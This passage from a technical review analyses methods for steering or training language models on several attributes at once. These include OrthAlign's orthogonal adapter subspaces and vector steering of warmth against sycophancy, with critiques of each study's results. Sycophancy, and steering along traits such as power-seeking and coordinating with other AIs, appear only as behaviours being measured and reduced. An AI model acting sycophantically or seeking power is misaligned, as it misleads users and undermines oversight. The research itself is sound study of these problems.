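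Few results show whether stating values for the other attributes holds them steady, since Wang and colleagues tested the verbosity value but reported only length. Stated values also can't hold an attribute steady if it has no label, such as refusal, which Dong and colleagues saw when they lowered humour.

Some combinations of attributes, such as helpful but incorrect replies, are also rare in the data. This limits any method that learns from examples, including SteerLM, because it needs some examples in which the target attribute changes and the off-target attribute doesn't.

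### Separate subspaces in the weights

In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a model for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in turn, and try to stop each stage from undoing the one before. They start from a Llama 3 model that already follows instructions. They measure harmlessness as the share of replies to harmful requests that a safety classifier labels safe, and helpfulness as a win rate from an LLM judge on AlpacaEval.

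| Training | Harmless replies | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO for harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% |

The two single-attribute rows show plain leakage. Training for harmlessness cost 14 points of helpfulness, and training for helpfulness cost 8 points of harmlessness.

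OrthAlign trains through low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze each weight matrix and add a trainable matrix ΔW to it. Here ΔW has rank 16, so it can change the layer's output in only 16 directions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train on the harmlessness comparisons and take the resulting ΔW.
2. Split it with a singular value decomposition, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … Each term measures how much of v the input contains, multiplies that by σ, and adds that much of u to the output. The u directions are all at right angles, and the terms with large σ carry the harmlessness training.
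3. Decide how many unused directions the next stage may have. Set σ for k of them to the average of the used ones, as if later training had filled them, and measure how far the reward on the harmlessness data falls. A search finds the largest k that keeps the fall within a tolerance.
4. Train on helpfulness, but multiply every gradient by P = ÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are the k chosen directions. This deletes any part of the update that would write to the harmlessness directions.

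If harmlessness used the first of three output directions, a gradient column of (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) would become (0, 0.2, 0.4). The same steps then apply to truthfulness.

The limit in step 3 is evidence that perpendicular directions do interfere, since otherwise the developer could hand over all the unused ones. In Lin and colleagues' measurements, the harmlessness reward fell from 3.72 with the original 16 directions to 1.83 with 42. Their default keeps at least two-thirds of the reward, which on these numbers allows about 12 extra directions. When they varied the number of directions directly, raising it from 12 to 26 cut harmless replies from 93.8% to 81.3%. Helpfulness stayed at about 64% to 66% from 14 directions upwards, so adding more did not improve it.

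They also offer a proof, but it supports the method less than it seems to. It assumes that the gradient of the safety score lies inside the protected subspace, so a small update perpendicular to that subspace leaves the score unchanged. But the proof defines the subspace by the curvature of the safety score, while the algorithm uses the singular vectors of ΔW, and these subspaces may differ. For larger updates, the theorem limits how far the safety score can rise, but a developer would want a limit on how far it can fall.

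Lin and colleagues compared OrthAlign with seven other methods. MODPO adds the other attributes' rewards to the DPO loss, and SPO does this one attribute at a time. RS-DPO samples several replies and trains on the pair with the largest gap in reward. Soups is a variant of rewarded soups. Knots and TSV-M use singular value decompositions to reduce conflicts between separately trained models before merging them. The table gives results for Llama 3 after training on all three attributes. The training data for helpfulness and truthfulness came from the UltraFeedback dataset.

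| Method | Harmless replies | Helpfulness win rate | TruthfulQA score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| MODPO | 56.5 | 71.4 | 65.8 | 64.6 |
| SPO | 58.4 | 71.1 | 64.2 | 64.6 |
| Soups | 56.2 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 60.2 |
| RS-DPO | 80.6 | 71.9 | 63.9 | 72.1 |
| TSV-M | 68.7 | 66.8 | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Knots | 82.3 | 63.7 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
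| OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

OrthAlign had the best average here and in the other three tests, which used Mistral, the HelpSteer2 dataset, or both. Its lead over plain DPO came almost entirely from harmlessness. DPO was slightly ahead on truthfulness in this table, and with HelpSteer2 data it beat OrthAlign on helpfulness by 4 points on Llama and 6 on Mistral.

OrthAlign mainly preserved harmlessness, which it trained first. In a test with only two attributes, 88.1% of replies were still harmless after helpfulness training, close to the 90.4% from harmlessness training alone, while plain DPO ended at 66.5%. The reverse order worked less well. Helpfulness training alone reached a win rate of 77.2%, which fell to 61.9% after OrthAlign trained for harmlessness. This 15-point drop is about as large as the 14 points the starting model lost when it was trained for harmlessness with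 no protection. Lin and colleagues call the method robust to training order because the averages of the two scores are close (79.6 and 77.3), but the order would matter to a developer who cares about helpfulness.

Adding the projection to three existing methods also raised both scores each time. Plain DPO, for example, went from 71.2% harmless and a 60.2% win rate to 93.8% and 65.7%. Restricting what helpfulness training can change shouldn't make it better at teaching helpfulness, so something besides reduced interference probably contributed, possibly less overfitting.

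The tests cover only the three trained attributes. Lin and colleagues didn't report reply length, tone or refusals of harmless requests, any of which could have changed.

### Two steering vectors in new coordinates

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to activations. Its leading example is a therapy chatbot that should be warm without agreeing with everything the patient says.

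Two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Let the sycophancy vector be s = (1, 0) and the warmth vector w = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The model's activation is x = (1, 2). To make the reply less sycophantic and warmer, ordinary steering computes

x − s + w = (0.6, 2.8)

- The position along s, measured by the dot product, goes from 1 to 0.6, a fall of 0.4 where the push was 1.
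- The position along w goes from 2.2 to 2.6, a rise of 0.4 where the push was 1.

Each push cancels 60% of the other, so the developer would have to push 2.5 times as far along each vector to move both positions by a full point, and strong pushes damage text.

Ogasawara and colleagues rewrite the activation as amounts of the two steering vectors:

x = a·s + b·w, which gives a = −0.5 and b = 2.5

They then change a or b, convert back, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Raising b by 1 gives (−0.5, 3.5) in the new coordinates, so a stays the same, and in that sense the traits are now independent.

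But converting back gives (1.6, 2.8), which is x + w, exactly what ordinary steering would have produced. The position along s has still risen from 1 to 1.6. If later layers detect sycophancy by something like that dot product, the reply becomes more sycophantic although a is the same. To hold the dot product still, the developer has to push along the part of w that is at right angles to s:

w − 0.6s = (0, 0.8)

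Removing the shared part moves the activation only 0.64 (1 − 0.6²) along w, while changing coordinates keeps both the full push and the overlap.

Neither is guaranteed to stop leakage. Leakage depends on whether the push overlaps with whatever the later layers process as sycophancy, which may not be the sycophancy steering vector. This fits Ong and colleagues' finding that cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly.

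The new coordinates do help with a different kind of steering, which sets an activation's position instead of adding to it. Ogasawara and colleagues scale each coordinate so that −1 is the average of the negative examples and +1 the average of the positive ones, and then move every activation to the same chosen value. With the original vectors, the order matters because setting the second position can change the first. Setting the position of x along s to 0 gives (0, 2), and then setting its position along w to 2 gives (0.24, 2.32), which moves the position along s back to 0.24. In the new coordinates, both positions end up exactly at their chosen values in either order.

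### Warmth without sycophancy

The main test gave Llama 2 7B Chat questions with two answers to choose from. Each warmth question had a very warm answer and a very cold one, both written by language models to give the same information. The table shows how often the model favoured the sycophantic answer and the warm answer. Strengths of −1 and +1 are the ends of the range over which the researchers found that a vector works.

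| Steering | Sycophantic answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Sycophancy −1 | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Warmth +1 | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, adding the plain vectors | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, adding in the new coordinates | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Both, setting in the new coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Steering against sycophancy more than halved the preference for warm answers. The model chose the very cold answer nearly three times out of four, although that answer was no more honest than the warm one. Adding warmth, however, hardly changed sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that fine-tuning for warmth did make models more sycophantic, so the two methods may have different side effects, though the models and tests also differ.

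Adding plain warmth recovered only 3.5 points. The new coordinates recovered about 16 points at the same level of sycophancy, but warmth was still almost 20 points below where it began. All the figures are multiples of half a point, which suggests around 200 test questions. If so, the gain from 30% to 42% is probably real, but the 4.5 points from adding warmth alone could be noise.

The change of coordinates can't explain the gain from 30% to 42%, because adding to one coordinate is the same as adding the plain vector. The two versions must differ in some other way, perhaps in how strongly they steer, but Ogasawara and colleagues don't say how. The 43% comes from setting the coordinate instead of adding to it, but the table has no row for setting without the new coordinates, so we can't tell how much the new coordinates contributed.

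Their other experiments do include that comparison, for pairs of traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, whose vectors have cosine similarities between 0.62 and 0.87. The table gives averages over those pairs. "Interference" is how much one trait's score varies as the researchers change the other trait's strength. "Range" is how far they could move one trait's score while holding the other at −1 or +1. Scores in the judged rows run from 0 to 10, and scores in the other rows are differences in the model's raw scores for the two answers.

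| Measure | Adding | Setting | Setting in new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference, Llama 2 (lower is better) | 1.51 | 0.98 or 0.36, depending on order | 0.83 |
| Range, Llama 2, other trait at −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Range, Llama 2, other trait at +1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Range, judged open-ended replies, other trait at −1 | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Range, judged open-ended replies, other trait at +1 | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |
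| Range, Qwen3 8B, other trait at −1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Range, Qwen3 8B, other trait at +1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

On the multiple-choice questions, most of the improvement came from setting instead of adding. Averaged over its two orders, setting with the original vectors had less interference than the new coordinates (0.67 against 0.83). The new coordinates split the interference evenly between the traits but didn't lower the total. In open-ended replies, setting with the original vectors had almost no effect. The new coordinates restored control, but only to 0.3 to 0.5 points above ordinary steering. On Qwen, ordinary steering had a wider range than the new coordinates when the other trait was at +1.

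A separate test steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthful, non-toxic and unbiased answers at once. Setting raised all three scores by 7 to 21 points, and the new coordinates made each gain slightly smaller. So the evidence is fairly good for setting but weaker for the change of coordinates, where it depends on the test.

### The missing examples

Ogasawara and colleagues plotted the activations for positive and negative examples of warmth and sycophancy. Hardly any fell in the quadrant for text that is warm but not sycophantic, even after the change of coordinates. The researchers think some examples show both traits, although their writers meant each to show only one.

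This is odd given how they built the warmth data. Language models wrote 1,000 sets of replies, and each set gives the same answer at five levels from very cold to very warm. In 503 sets, the answer should contradict something the user believes. Another language model checked these sets and found no reply that endorsed the belief, so their very warm replies are warm without being sycophantic, as designed. If the plot includes these replies and they still fall outside that quadrant, the sycophancy vector probably doesn't track agreement with a mistaken user very well. It came from a separate dataset and may reflect friendliness or some other difference in that data.

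Another explanation, given in the appendix, is that the model's representations of high sycophancy and low warmth overlap. But if they do, it seems that steering against sycophancy should have made the model warmer, and it made the model less warm.

Few examples are warm without being sycophantic, so steering towards that combination is extrapolation. Vector arithmetic can produce an activation that represents "warm, not sycophantic", but the later layers may rarely have processed anything similar, so they may not turn it into a kind correction. Better data might help more than adjusting the geometry of the vectors. A sycophancy vector computed from pairs of equally warm replies, one agreeing with a mistaken user and one correcting them, would contain much less warmth to begin with.

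The warmth vector is also confounded with length. The very warm reply was longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of sets, by 7.7 words on average, although the researchers had tried to keep length from predicting warmth. Steering towards warmth may therefore make replies longer.

### Why the personality studies disagree

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, steered five models along the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Some of their trait vectors overlap a good deal. The cosine similarity is 0.68 between extraversion and openness, −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism, and only 0.04 between extraversion and conscientiousness. Making all five vectors perpendicular weakened steering substantially, though they give no figures. They instead removed the overlap only between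 pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the shared parts carry meaning the model needs to write coherently. Geometry would also explain some of the loss. Their table of similarities implies that, after everything a vector shares with the other four is removed, the remainder points 65% to 83% as strongly along the original trait, even when scaled back to full length. Openness loses the most and conscientiousness the least. Ogasawara and colleagues' change of coordinates avoids this loss because it leaves the vectors unchanged. Both groups say they orthogonalise, but only Bhandari and colleagues' strict version removes the overlap from the steering vectors.

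Bhandari and colleagues measured the drawbacks of orthogonality but not its benefit, since they didn't report how steering one trait changed the other four. They also tested general ability, where the side effects differed between models. Making Ministral 8B more agreeable lowered its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard reasoning questions, from 83% to 75%, while making it less agreeable left accuracy nearly unchanged at 84%. On Llama 3 8B, neither change affected accuracy. The Ministral result resembles the loss of accuracy in warm models, but raising neuroticism also lowered Ministral's accuracy on the same test, by 9 points, so the loss isn't specific to agreeableness.

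*PERSONA* seems to show that traits barely interfere with each other even when their vectors aren't orthogonalised. Its main experiment steered a Qwen model to be outgoing at a fixed strength and varied the strength of a compassion vector from −1 to +2. Extraversion moved by at most 1.2 points out of 100, while agreeableness moved by up to 7.4.

Extraversion and agreeableness are easy to separate. Their similarity is only 0.25 in Bhandari and colleagues' table, though that figure is for a different model. Agreeableness, the target, also moved little because the model already scored 91 on it, which made a cross-effect harder to detect. Extraversion moved about a ninth as much as agreeableness, and in the same direction at all five layers tested.

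Comparing two of the study's tables shows a larger cross-effect. With no other steering, subtracting the compassion vector lowered agreeableness by 19 points, from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector also applied, the same subtraction lowered it by only 5.7, from 91.0 to 85.3. If the set-ups match, as they appear to, the outgoing vector blocked about 70% of the intended change. The two vectors pulled agreeableness in opposite directions, as happens when Ogasawara and colleagues steer warmth up and sycophancy down. Adding the compassion vector gave nearly the same scores with or without the outgoing vector, perhaps because agreeableness was already close to its maximum.

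The studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Interference is small when the traits' vectors barely overlap, or when both pushes go the same way and the score has little room to rise. It is large when the vectors overlap and the pushes oppose each other, which is usually the case when someone wants an unusual combination of traits.

The choice of layer may also matter. *PERSONA* added its vectors at a single layer. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, steer each trait at its own layer, one after another, and report that this naive chaining makes the text incoherent before the traits change much. They attribute this to a data mismatch. Each vector comes from a classifier trained on an unsteered model's activations to separate high-trait from low-trait text. Once an earlier vector has shifted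 the activations, a later classifier receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

To fix this, they train the classifiers in order, each on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already steered along the earlier traits at random strengths. Because the random shift is unrelated to the new trait, the classifier learns to ignore it, which makes the new vector roughly perpendicular to the shift as it appears at the classifier's layer. This kind of independence is more relevant than a right angle between two vectors from an unsteered model, because it accounts for how the layers in between change the earlier shift.

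They tested the method on Llama 3 8B, with a target of high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism, and on two other models. A GPT-4 judge scored replies to questionnaire items. The model reached the target profile with little change in the other traits, while a DPO-trained model stayed close to the baseline. The replies were at most 20 tokens long, so the test doesn't show whether the profile holds over a full answer or what else changes. The vectors are also trained in sequence. If the extraversion vector is trained first, it isn't trained on activations steered for neuroticism, so any protection it has comes from the later vectors learning to avoid interfering with it.
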